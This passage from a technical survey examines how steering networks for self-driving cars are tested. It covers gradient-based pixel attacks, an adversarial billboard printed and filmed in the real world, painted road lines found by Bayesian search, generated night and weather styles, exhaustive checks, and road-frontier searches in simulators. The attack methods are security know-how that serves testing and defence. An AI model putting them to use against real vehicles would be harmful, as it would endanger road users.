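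Brightness has little effect here because the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. In a two-pixel image with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, they cancel completely, so the network would pass every small brightness test. Changing each pixel independently by up to *e* could still move its steering by 0.6*e*, so passing lighting tests does not bound the worst case.

The gap can be much wider in a real image. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. If their gradients all had the same size and random signs, their sum would typically be about √30,000 ≈ 173 times a single gradient in size. The sum of their absolute values would be 30,000 times a single gradient, or about 173 times larger than the plain sum. Real gradients aren't random, so this only gives a sense of scale.

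Running more random tests doesn't rule out a severe failure either. If a network fails on a share *p* of images, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this only limits how often the network fails, and an untested image could still make it steer all the way to one side. A rate of 0.1% would also allow 108 failures an hour at 30 frames a second.

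### Gradient search over every pixel

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, ran five searches on three single-frame networks trained on Udacity images. (This is separate from their work on RMT.) A search succeeded on a frame if it changed the steering by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Search | How it alters the frames | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
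|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | Takes a few steps along the gradient | 59% | 32% | 16% |
| Opt | Looks for a small change that reaches a target angle | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| Opt_uni | Looks for one change to use on all frames | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | Trains a generative network to make a change for each frame | 100% | 99.5% | 98% |
| AdvGAN_uni | Trains a generative network to make one change for all frames | 99.8% | 96% | 96% |

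These networks were fairly accurate on ordinary frames, with an RMSE of 0.09 to 0.11 compared with 0.21 for always predicting zero. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent very poor worst-case behaviour. The results for a single change applied to all frames are especially striking, because they can't come from a few unusually fragile images.

The threshold of 0.3 is large if a label of 1 means 25 degrees at the front wheels, because a car that should go straight would be about 2.4 metres off course after ten metres. If the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, the car would be only about 36 centimetres off. Most of these searches aim for a change of 0.3 instead of the largest possible change, so their success rates don't show how much the steering could change.

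The table also doesn't show how much each search changed the images. AdvGAN could change a value by up to 0.3, which is about 77 of 255 levels if the images use a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large would be visible if it affected much of the frame. The five searches were allowed different changes, so IT-FGSM's low success rate doesn't necessarily mean it would do worse than the others under the same limits.

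Deng and colleagues magnified the changes from the two AdvGAN searches and found that the changes looked like the yellow and white lane lines in the original frame. This suggests that lane lines strongly influence the networks' steering, as they should, and that very faint imitations can also influence it.

Altered images that misled one network rarely misled another. The success rate was below 10% in 17 of the 18 combinations of search method, source network and target network. In the remaining combination, a change made for VGG16 misled DAVE-2 in 30% of cases. Deng and colleagues conclude that companies should keep the details of their networks secret. But they tried only images made for another network. An attacker or tester who can run the target network repeatedly can search for misleading images without knowing its weights.

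The low transfer rates also suggest that DeepXplore's comparison between networks could detect such changes. Deng and colleagues tried a related check that needs only one network. It simplifies the image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it slightly, then tests whether the steering changes. This uses a metamorphic relation to detect altered images. At the best threshold, it caught 78% of them and raised a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images, which is more than one false alarm every second at 30 frames a second.

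Deng and colleagues assume that an attacker has installed malware in the car that can alter camera images before they reach the network. Someone with that much access might be able to change the steering command directly, so the scenario is rather narrow as a security threat, but the measured sensitivity is still real.

### One picture for a whole drive

A pattern on a billboard needs no malware. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, used gradients to look for a single printed picture that would mislead a steering network throughout a drive past it:

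$$\max_{\Delta}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+p_i(\Delta)),A_i\big)$$

Δ is the picture, and *p*<sub>i</sub> places it where the billboard appears in frame *i*. *A*<sub>i</sub> is the reference steering angle, and *L* measures the error. Misleading the network may require a spot on the billboard to be brighter in one frame and darker in another, so choosing one picture for the whole drive means compromising between frames.

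Zhou and colleagues first pasted their pictures digitally into seven recorded scenes. The average change in steering was more than 10 degrees in six scenes for DAVE-orig, more than 16.7 degrees in all seven for DAVE-norminit, and from 0.44 to 25 degrees for DAVE-dropout, depending on the scene. They attribute DAVE-dropout's resistance partly to dropout, which they say may switch off some of the neurons that respond to the billboard. That is doubtful, because standard software turns dropout off after training. Their other explanation, which is more convincing, is that this network's training images were cropped to show only the road, so it had less opportunity to learn to respond to things beside it.

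They then printed pictures for a 6-by-4-foot billboard and filmed it while a person drove past at 20 miles per hour. The table compares the average steering error that their search predicted with the error they measured on the new videos.

| Light | Picture that steers left: predicted → measured | Picture that steers right: predicted → measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 23.3° → 8.9° | 20.1° → 15.5° |
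| Dusk | 42.3° → 26.4° | 26.5° → 8.5° |
| Cloudy | 9.7° → 4.9° | 20.4° → 11.4° |

Printing and filming the pictures removed between 23% and 68% of the effect, although Zhou and colleagues write that the measured error was often only slightly smaller than predicted. The steering still moved in the intended direction in all six tests, which is good evidence that the effect can survive changes in distance, angle and light.

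Whether it would push a car out of its lane is less clear. Of 900 frames, 268 had errors above 19.8 degrees, which Zhou and colleagues consider dangerous because they calculate that an error of that size would move the car one metre sideways in a third of a second. Their formula assumes the car is already pointing off course by the full steering error, but a turning car follows an arc. At 20 miles per hour, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles would move about 56 centimetres sideways in that time if 19.8 degrees is the front-wheel angle. If it is the steering-wheel angle, as they describe the Udacity labels, the car would move less than 4 centimetres.

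This was still an offline test, because no network controlled the car. The main comparison was with a blank white board. A comparison with an ordinary advertisement of the same size would have separated the effect of the search from the effect of putting any colourful object beside the road.

### Searching over things in the scene

A tester can vary scene parameters, such as fog density or the position of a mark on the road, instead of individual pixels. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) proposes searching over such changes and judging the results by a requirement on the whole system, though it describes its experiments as preliminary. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version in which an altered scene counts as a failure only if it makes the system break a rule such as "stay in the lane". Under this definition, a steering angle that changes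 by 5 degrees for one frame isn't a failure if the car stays in its lane.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues ran a search of this kind in the CARLA simulator in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). They painted black lines on the road and varied the lines' position, angle and spacing. The main network they tested had learned from human driving and controlled the simulated car's steering, throttle and brakes. They could not calculate gradients through the simulator, so they had to run the drive to evaluate each pattern, which took 20 to 40 seconds.

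A grid search tries evenly spaced values of every parameter, so the number of runs grows quickly as parameters are added. Boloor and colleagues needed about 375 runs for a single line, 1,440 for two parallel lines and 12,960 for two lines at any angle to each other. They estimate 45 days for the last search, but 12,960 runs at their stated speed would take three to six days. Even at that speed, adding more parameters would make a grid search impractical.

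They therefore turned to Bayesian optimisation. The program builds a statistical model of the results so far, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untried pattern. It then tries the pattern with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far, *y*<sub>max</sub>:

$$EI=(\mu-y_{max})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y_{max}}{\sigma}$$

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. A pattern with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 has an expected improvement of 1.15, so the program tries the second pattern. After 400 random runs and 600 guided ones, this method had found more distinct successful patterns than either random or grid search with the same number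 of runs.

The results depended heavily on the score the program tried to maximise. The table gives the share of 600 guided runs that ended in each kind of failure.

| Score | Wrong lane, left bend | Wrong lane, straight road | Wrong lane, right bend | Collision, right bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 82% | 1% | 25% | 10% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35% | 76% | 40% | 24% |
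| Sum of absolute changes in steering | 99.8% | 77% | 100% | 95% |

Adding up the steering angles did badly on the straight road because opposite changes cancel, which is also why brightness had little effect on the toy image. If a pattern makes the car steer 5 degrees too far left and the network then corrects by 5 degrees to the right, the changes add up to zero, although their absolute values add up to 10.

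Bayesian optimisation keeps returning to patterns like those that have already worked, so these percentages measure how well it concentrated on failures. The 95% for right-hand bends shouldn't be read as the chance that a line painted at random will cause a crash.

A failure found this way can be easier to understand than one caused by scattered pixel changes. Boloor and colleagues looked at what activated the network and concluded that it had partly responded to the painted lines as if they were the kind of kerb or barrier it often encountered on left-hand bends. An engineer could check this directly by adding real skid marks and repaired tarmac to the test data.

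Gradients can also guide a search over painted patterns if the tester has access to the network's weights. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (2020) pastes the pattern into the camera image in a way that lets the program calculate how each pattern parameter affects the steering. The resulting patterns made a simulated car leave its path and crash. The output of a gradient search depends on what the tester lets it change, so it doesn't have to be meaningless pixel noise.

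### Searching for the worst kind of night

Some conditions, such as rain at night, are hard to describe with a few numbers because they combine headlights, reflections, cloud and blurred glass. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to supply the parameters. Its tool, TACTIC, uses MUNIT, a model related to DeepRoad's UNIT. MUNIT separates an image into content, such as the road and trees, and style, such as the light and weather. It can produce many rainy versions of a frame by combining the same content with different styles, whereas UNIT produces only one.

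TACTIC starts with a random style and applies it to all 5,614 frames of the Udacity test set. It then changes the style slightly, applies the new version to the same frames and keeps whichever scores better. It stops after 100 attempts in a row without improvement. The score is

$$F(s)=F_c(s)+\frac{F_d(s)}{F_d(s)+1}$$

where *F*<sub>d</sub> is the average change in steering for style *s* and *F*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the remaining neuron-coverage regions that the style newly reaches. If *F*<sub>d</sub> is in degrees, doubling the average change from 10 to 20 adds only 0.043 to the score, the same as reaching another 4.3% of the uncovered regions. Once the steering is already bad, the search may therefore spend much of its effort on coverage. Li and colleagues regard it as proven that coverage leads to more varied behaviour, which is more than the evidence supports.

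They repeated the search until they had four styles for each kind of weather. The table shows the percentage of the 22,456 resulting images that changed DAVE-orig's steering by more than 20 degrees. I calculated the percentages from their average counts.

| Conditions | Four random styles | Random search | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Rain | 0.2% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Night | 1.2% | 21% | 61% |
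| Snow by day | 0.9% | 3% | 15% |
| Snow at night | 12% | 66% | 80% |

The network looks fairly robust under random night styles, but most frames fail under the worst styles that TACTIC found. Random search, which keeps the best of many unrelated styles, shows how much of this increase in failures comes from trying more styles. Trying more styles accounts for most of the increase for snow at night but very little of it for rain, so the step-by-step search clearly helped for rain.

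TACTIC searches for the weather style that is worst on average across all the roads in the test set. It has to use the same style for every frame, which makes the result more useful than a collection of unrelated bad images, because an engineer can look at one style and ask what those 5,614 frames have in common. But a style is a list of unlabelled numbers, so someone still has to work out whether the glare, the darkness or the reflections caused the errors.

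TACTIC also has DeepRoad's validity problem, probably in a worse form, because a search that rewards large steering changes will favour any style that bends or erases part of the road. Baresi and colleagues later checked that the road kept its shape, but Li and colleagues didn't. The low failure rate in sunshine is somewhat reassuring because it shows that redrawing a scene and searching for a bad style don't always cause large errors, but it doesn't rule out distortion at night.

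Thirty-four people compared TACTIC's images with real ones. In 44% of the comparisons, they couldn't tell which was more realistic. When the images came from DeepTest, they chose the real photograph 94% of the time. This makes TACTIC's images much better test material than those made with DeepTest's filters, but a realistic image of a night scene can still show conditions that almost never occur.

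### Trying every setting

If the set of allowed changes is small enough, a tester can try all of them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, which does this. It relies on digital images consisting of whole numbers. Brightening an image by 10.2 or 10.4 levels gives the same picture after rounding, so a range from −100 to 100 contains only about 200 different shifts. Similarly, a rotated pixel moves to a new place only when it crosses the midpoint between two positions, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels has at most 8,370 different versions when rotated between −2 and 2 degrees.

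VeriVis runs the network on every version of an image and checks that the steering stays within a tolerance *t* of its original value. If it always does, this proves that the steering stays within *t* for that image and range. Pei and colleagues used ten images for each test and a tolerance of 0.1, less than twice Rambo's typical error on ordinary frames. Dividing their average number of violations by the largest possible number of versions gives roughly these shares.

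| Network | Brightness, −100 to 100 | Contrast, 0.5 to 2 times | Rotation, −2 to 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| DAVE-orig | 18% | 35% | 14% |
| DAVE-norminit | 40% | 57% | 21% |
| DAVE-dropout | 28% | 18% | 4% |

These figures show that simple changes to one parameter can disturb all four networks, without altering pixels individually. They aren't failure rates for driving, because thousands of the versions are nearly identical and big changes in brightness are less common than small ones.

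Complete checking also reveals errors that spot checks could miss. For an image classifier, Pei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which brightness shifts caused errors. If steering networks behave the same way, DeepTest's ten settings could easily miss the shifts that cause errors. A linear network would have its largest error at one end of the range, so results like this show where the linear approximation fails.

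The paper reports that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times more violations than a gradient search. This ratio compares the number of bad brightness settings, not the size of the errors. A gradient search might find one very bad setting and stop, while VeriVis also counts the settings next to it. The paper also reports that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average, but that figure matches the results for an image classifier and does not measure performance on steering.

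The main limitation is that combining changes multiplies the number of versions to check. Checking one image with Rambo took 1.6 seconds for brightness and about four minutes for rotation, but checking every combination of the two would take about 13 hours. A proof for one frame also doesn't cover the next frame, or anything outside the chosen range.

### What each search needs and what it finds

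| Search | Access needed | Reported cost | Realism | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, every pixel | The network's weights | 0.04 to 0.24 seconds per frame for the two searches that treat each frame separately | Patterns that a camera wouldn't record by chance | A very similar image gets very different steering |
| Gradients, billboard | Weights and videos of the road | Several hundred rounds over the videos | A printable picture that someone would have to put there | One roadside object can influence many frames |
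| Bayesian, painted lines | A simulator and the ability to run the network | About 6 to 11 hours for 1,000 runs, one at a time | Simple marks in a simulated scene | A mark that can be described makes the car leave its lane |
| Evolutionary, generated weather | The network's angles and neuron outputs | About 15 hours per style | Often convincing, but the road may have changed | The steering is unstable in one kind of weather |
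| Every setting | The ability to run the network | From under a second to 10 minutes per image | Simple camera effects | An exact answer for one image and one range |

No method in the table is best for every purpose. Pixel gradients are the fastest way to show that a network is sensitive, but they are the least helpful for identifying which roads to avoid. Tests with painted lines or generated weather take hours, but the failures they find are easier to connect to driving. Every method except complete checking gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

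### Worst cases or likely conditions

One argument for using the worst case is that nobody knows how often every condition occurs. If a proof shows that no change in *C* moves the steering by more than 1 degree, that limit holds whether the change comes from rain, dirt, a failing sensor or an attacker. An average over test images gives no such assurance, because it depends on the tester choosing the right images in the right proportions. A large fleet will also meet conditions that no individual tester would think of.

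But this assurance covers only changes in *C*. If *C* contains pixel changes of up to 3 levels, it leaves out almost all real rain and fog, which change many pixels by much more. A network could have a very small worst-case error over *C* and still fail in ordinary fog.

The worst pixel changes are also extremely unlikely to happen by chance. If random noise moves every pixel in the four-pixel example up or down by *e*, the steering typically moves by

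$$e\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}=0.45e$$

compared with 0.85*e* in the worst case. With 30,000 values and gradients of equal size, the typical effect would be only 1/173 of the worst one. A network can therefore be nearly immune to camera noise and still be very vulnerable to a deliberate pattern of the same strength.

For accidents without an attacker, how often a condition occurs matters as much as how badly the network handles it. Suppose one night in 100 resembles the worst styles in TACTIC's night results, with 61% of frames failing, and the others resemble the random styles, with 1.2% failing. The overall failure rate is then 1.8%, and the worst nights cause about a third of the failures. If only one night in 10,000 is that bad, the overall rate stays at 1.2%, and improving ordinary nights would prevent many more failures. Nobody has measured how often real nights look like either set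 of styles, so an engineer can't decide from the search alone which to fix first.

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to find likely failures in bad weather instead of merely severe ones. They test perception with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, but a tester could also score steering failures by likelihood. But such a search needs a reasonable model of the weather, and mistakes in that model affect the result.

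A pattern that rarely occurs by chance still matters if an attacker can produce it deliberately. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on current end-to-end driving systems in closed-loop CARLA simulations and found that altering only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse. Current systems therefore share the worst-case sensitivity of the small networks from 2016. The paper also presents a detector for such attacks, but tests it only against attackers who don't know about it. Evading the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which the paper describes as difficult to produce amid ordinary interference.

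## Searching a simulator for the edge of lane-keeping ability

A worst-case search returns the most severe failure it can find, but it doesn't show how far that failure is from ordinary driving. Some testers instead look for the point at which a steering network begins to fail. They build roads in a simulator and run closed-loop tests, in which the network drives a car along each road and fails if the car leaves its lane.

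Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. The program searches for pairs of similar roads where the network drives safely on one and leaves the lane on the other. Together, these pairs sample the network's frontier of behaviours. Riccio and Tonella relate this to ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, which requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. An engineer can look at the roads on the frontier, where failures begin, and judge whether such roads exist.

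### From control points to a road

Each road starts as a list of ten control points on a flat plane. The program joins them with a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through its control points in order. Four consecutive points determine each stretch of the curve, which runs between the middle two. In the standard version, the midpoint of the stretch between *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> is

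$$\frac{-P_0+9P_1+9P_2-P_3}{16}$$

If the program moves one control point 6 metres sideways, the midpoints of the two stretches that meet there move 3.4 metres the same way. The midpoint of the next stretch on either side moves 0.4 metres the opposite way, and the rest of the road stays where it was. The program can therefore sharpen one bend without redrawing the whole road.

The simulator, BeamNG, turns the curve into a two-lane asphalt road across green grass, in clear weather. DeepJanus rejects a road if it starts and ends at the same point, extends outside a square of fixed size, or crosses itself. These rules don't limit how sharp a bend can be.

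The car has to stay in the right-hand lane, and the program scores each drive by

$$eval=\min\left(\frac{w}{2}-d\right)$$

where *w* is the width of the lane and *d* is the distance from the car's centre of mass to the lane's centre. The minimum is over the whole drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3. The score becomes negative only when about half of the car is over the line. A car 1.8 metres wide starts to cross the line at 1.1 metres, so some of the drives that count as safe would alarm a passenger.

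### A frontier with one parameter

Suppose each test road has a single bend of radius *R*, and the car always takes it at 15 miles per hour in a 4-metre lane. Network A drifts 30/*R* metres from the lane's centre, and network B drifts 22/*R* metres.

| Bend radius | Network A's drift | Network B's drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 16 m | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |
| 14 m | 2.1 m (fails) | 1.6 m |
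| 12 m | 2.5 m (fails) | 1.8 m |
| 10 m | 3.0 m (fails) | 2.2 m (fails) |
| 8 m | 3.8 m (fails) | 2.8 m (fails) |

A search for the largest error would return the 8-metre bend for both networks. The length of a list of failures would depend on how many tight bends the tester tried. The frontier is at 15 metres for A and 11 metres for B, however many tests the tester runs. If engineers never build a bend tighter than 14.3 metres for this speed, only A fails on any roads that could exist.

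DeepJanus defines a road by ten control points and fixes the first, which leaves 18 coordinates to vary, so the frontier is a surface with 17 dimensions. No search can trace all of it, so DeepJanus is designed to spread its pairs widely.

### How DeepJanus searches

DeepJanus uses an evolutionary search in which each candidate *x* is a pair of roads, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>. It maximises one objective and minimises the other:

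$$f_1(x)=spars(x,A)-k\,dist(m_1,m_2)$$

$$f_2(x)=\begin{cases}eval(m_1)\times eval(m_2)&\text{if this is positive}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second objective, *f*<sub>2</sub>, guides the search toward pairs at the frontier from either side. For network A in the toy example, bends of 20 and 19 metres score 0.50 and 0.42, with a product of 0.21. Bends of 12 and 11 metres score −0.50 and −0.73, and their product is also positive, at 0.36. Bends of 15.5 and 14.5 metres have scores of opposite sign, so *f*<sub>2</sub> falls to its minimum of −1.

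The first objective rewards variety. *A* is an archive of the frontier pairs found so far, and *spars* is the distance from the new pair to the nearest one in it. *dist* measures how much editing it takes to turn one road's sequence of points and angles into the other's. The weight *k* is meant to keep the two roads in a pair similar, but for roads it is only 0.01. A distance of 20 units between the two roads therefore lowers the objective by only 0.2, while the archive normally accepts a new pair only if it is more than 35 units from the others. As a result, the search gives far more weight to variety than to similarity within a pair.

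1. The program generates random roads and keeps 12 that the network drives safely.
2. It copies each road and moves a control point in the copy, which makes a pair.
3. The network drives both roads in every pair.
4. A frontier pair enters the archive if it is more than 35 units from its nearest neighbour there. If it is closer, the program keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar roads.
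5. The program selects pairs that no other pair beats on both objectives, and prefers those in less crowded regions.
6. It moves a control point in one road of each selected pair. It also replaces up to two of the weakest pairs with new ones, preferably from starting roads that haven't yet led to the frontier.
7. It returns to step 3, for 100 generations in total.

Riccio and Tonella summarise the result by the frontier's radius, the average distance of its roads *S* from a straight road Ω:

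$$radius(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}dist(m,\Omega)$$

The safe roads give an inner radius, and the failing ones give an outer radius. A larger radius should mean that the network can handle roads that differ more from a straight one. But a long series of gentle bends can also be far from a straight road by this measure, even though it is easy to drive.

### A well-trained and a poorly trained network

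To see whether the frontier reflects a network's quality, Riccio and Tonella trained two networks based on DAVE-2 to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which has access to the exact shape of the road. They trained one poorly, on a single wavy road, and the other well, on a larger set that included 30 varied roads. They then ran DeepJanus ten times on each network.

They counted a failing road as valid if its tightest bend met an American highway guideline, which sets a minimum radius of 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car.

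| | Poorly trained | Well trained |
|---|---|---|
| Failing roads on the frontier | 229 | 142 |
| Valid under the guideline | 56 (24%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Average tightest bend of the invalid roads | 40.4 feet | 37.4 feet |
| Inner radius of the frontier | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Outer radius of the frontier | 55.6 | 57.2 |

The well-trained network's only valid failure exceeded the minimum by 0.37 feet, or 11 centimetres. The two networks differ clearly in their share of valid roads.

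The frontier's radius distinguishes the two networks much less well. The inner radius differs by 6% (*p* = 0.018) and the outer by 3% (*p* = 0.093). The paper calls both differences significant, but the second *p*-value is above the paper's threshold of 0.05. The comparison was also easy, since one network was trained on only one road shape. A developer would more often need to compare two fairly good networks.

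Riccio and Tonella also showed crowdworkers pairs of roads, one from each frontier, and asked which was easier to drive. Two people judged each pair. In 79 of 100 pairs, both chose the road from the poorly trained network's frontier. In 9 pairs both chose the other road, and in 12 they disagreed. The design included only 90 real comparisons, so the 100 probably include ten attention checks with obvious answers, but the preference is strong even without them.

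### Are the failures just extreme roads?

By the guideline, 141 of the well-trained network's 142 failures are on roads nobody would build, so a developer could dismiss them. Riccio and Tonella accept this argument and treat a frontier outside the valid roads as a sign of adequate quality.

However, a road can break the guideline and still be drivable. Taking a bend with a 47-foot radius at 15 miles per hour requires a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s², about a third of gravity. The average invalid road on the well-trained network's frontier requires about 4 m/s², and ordinary tyres have enough grip for that on dry asphalt.

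The poorly trained network's training road also breaks the guideline. It follows *y* = 10 sin(*x*/10) in metres, so its tightest bends have a radius of 10 metres, or 33 feet. The autopilot drove this road at up to 15 miles per hour to produce the training data, though it may have slowed down for the tightest bends. The well-trained network therefore typically failed on gentler bends than the autopilot had driven. Few public roads have such bends, but they can occur in car parks and on mountain hairpins.

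The weather and the speed limit were also the same in every test. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a network whose frontier is safely outside the guideline at 15 miles per hour could fail on valid roads at a higher speed. Fog might also cause such failures.

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) answers the objection more directly by keeping the road fixed. Its program, GenBo, tests the network on the closed track used for training, where the network can normally complete two laps. GenBo changes only the car's starting position, direction and speed. It looks for two similar starting states, one from which the network stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds and one from which it doesn't.

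GenBo starts with two states from which the network succeeds. It makes both harder up to three times by moving the car further from the lane's centre, turning it further from the road's direction or raising its speed. If the network fails from both hardest states, GenBo tries a pair from the middle of the sequence, then searches the easier or harder half. The two states must stay within 40 centimetres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees of each other. In one pair, the network recovered at about 24 km/h but lost control at about 27 km/h from the same position and direction.

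Biagiola and Tonella used the Donkey Car simulator to test DAVE-2 at four stages of training, with nine searches for each stage. They compared GenBo with a simpler evolutionary search, and also placed the autopilot in each failing state GenBo found.

| Network | Pairs per search, GenBo | Pairs per search, simpler method | Autopilot recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least trained | 10.7 | 5.2 | 100% |
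| Second stage | 7.8 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Third stage | 4.8 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Best trained | 5.9 | 0.8 | 89% |

In most of these states a competent driver could have avoided the failure, so neither the road nor the laws of physics can take the blame. (Biagiola and Tonella also use the recoverable states as training data.)

GenBo compares networks by placing each one in the others' difficult states. The least trained network recovered from only 20% of the second-stage network's failing states, while the second-stage network recovered from 96% of the least trained network's. This comparison separates networks better than a frontier's radius does. GenBo's version of the radius, based on position, direction and speed, did not distinguish the autopilot from the three better networks.

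GenBo's rules also allow extreme starting states. A car can start at the edge of its lane, pointing 20 degrees away from the road's direction at 30 km/h, which would carry it sideways at 2.8 metres per second. The autopilot's recoveries show that most of the failing states are survivable, but they don't show how often a car would get into them.

### A map of road features

A frontier pair shows where one road becomes too hard, but not which feature of the road is responsible. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) therefore arranges tests on a grid. One axis might be the number of turns and the other the radius of the tightest bend, with up to 25 divisions on each. Each cell holds the worst drive found so far for that combination.

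The program picks a filled cell at random, moves a control point in its road and simulates a drive on the new road. It stores the new road in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the car drove better on the road already there. Suppose a road with four turns and a tightest bend of 15 metres has a score of 0.3. A new road with the same features and a score of 0.1 replaces it, even if the car has already failed on roads in other cells. This makes the program explore easy roads as well as hard ones.

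In ten-hour runs on a DAVE-2 network in BeamNG, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the grid's axes, compared with 5.2 for DeepJanus. These totals aren't directly comparable because DeepJanus's archive leaves out most near-duplicates by design. The number of grid cells with at least one failure is a fairer measure. When the axes were the car's average distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53.4 cells, compared with 5.1 for DeepJanus. With other axes, DeepHyperion's average was as low as 10.5.

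Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for cells in which over 80% of the generated roads caused failures. They found clear regions of such cells on two maps, both with the car's average distance from the lane centre as an axis. These maps were the least informative about roads, because a car that drives close to the line is obviously more likely to cross it. No clear region appeared when both axes described only the road (the number of turns and the tightest bend), so an engineer couldn't tell from these two features which roads the network would fail on.

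### Road generators in competition

Researchers have also compared road generators in a series of competitions. According to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), the 2023 task was to test a lane-keeping system in BeamNG on a flat two-lane road across a grass field. The organisers' software rejected roads that crossed themselves or turned too sharply, so their rules were stricter than DeepJanus's.

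The competition measured the proportion of the car outside its lane at each moment. This measure is more sensitive than DeepJanus's score because it starts to rise as soon as one side of the car crosses the line.

WOGAN, an entrant in 2022 and 2023, uses a generative model to propose roads and describes each one by five curvature values instead of control points. Curvature is the inverse of a bend's radius, so a car that follows a curvature of 0.05 per metre for 15 metres turns by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees. Capping the curvature values directly limits how sharply the road can bend. But changing an early value rotates all of the road after it, whereas moving a control point on a spline changes only the nearby stretches.

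In a new competition in 2025, tools selected which simulated roads to test instead of generating roads. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compares the five tools with a baseline. Selection is useful because simulations are slow, and many roads are so easy that the car almost always passes. SDC-Scissor, an earlier selection tool, predicts from a road's geometry whether it is safe or unsafe (*An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, 2025). A tester can then skip the roads predicted to be safe, but will miss a failure if one of those roads is actually unsafe.

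### When the same test passes and fails

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nothing in it has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and the timing of parallel processes among the causes. If the network receives a camera frame slightly late, it steers slightly late, so the next frame shows a different view.

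Measured rates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the SDC-Scissor paper, found that 1% to 5% of its road tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that a third of the whole driving scenarios it ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). These scenarios can include traffic and traffic lights, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that BeamNG is more stable than CARLA.

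Even a low rate of chance failures can distort a search for rare failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 roads always cause a failure and each of the other 990 has a 3% chance of failing on any run. One run of each road gives about 40 failures, about 30 of them by chance. If the tester counts only roads that fail twice in a row, about one chance failure remains. In practice the instability is probably concentrated in certain roads, so repetition removes fewer of the chance failures.

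Tests on the frontier are especially likely to be flaky. Suppose network A's drift in the toy example varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On a 20-metre bend it has 50 centimetres to spare and practically never fails. On a 15.5-metre bend it has only 6 centimetres to spare and fails 26% of the time, and on a 14.5-metre bend it fails 75% of the time. The pair therefore gives the expected result, a pass at 15.5 metres and a failure at 14.5, in only 56% of repetitions.

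Biagiola and Tonella describe their boundary pairs as inherently flaky for this reason. GenBo runs each new pair three more times and keeps it if one state passes and the other fails in at least two of those runs. Biagiola and Tonella then repeat each pair ten times and keep it if it shows this difference even once, which is a lenient test. Suppose the network had a 50% chance of passing from each state, and either state could be the one that fails. The pair would survive the first check half the time and the second 99.9% of the time. Some boundary pairs could therefore consist of two equally difficult states. DeepJanus's published algorithm has no step for repeating a drive.

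A failure probability for each road would be more informative than a single pass-or-fail result, but estimating it requires many more simulations. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigates whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer repetitions.

### When simulators disagree

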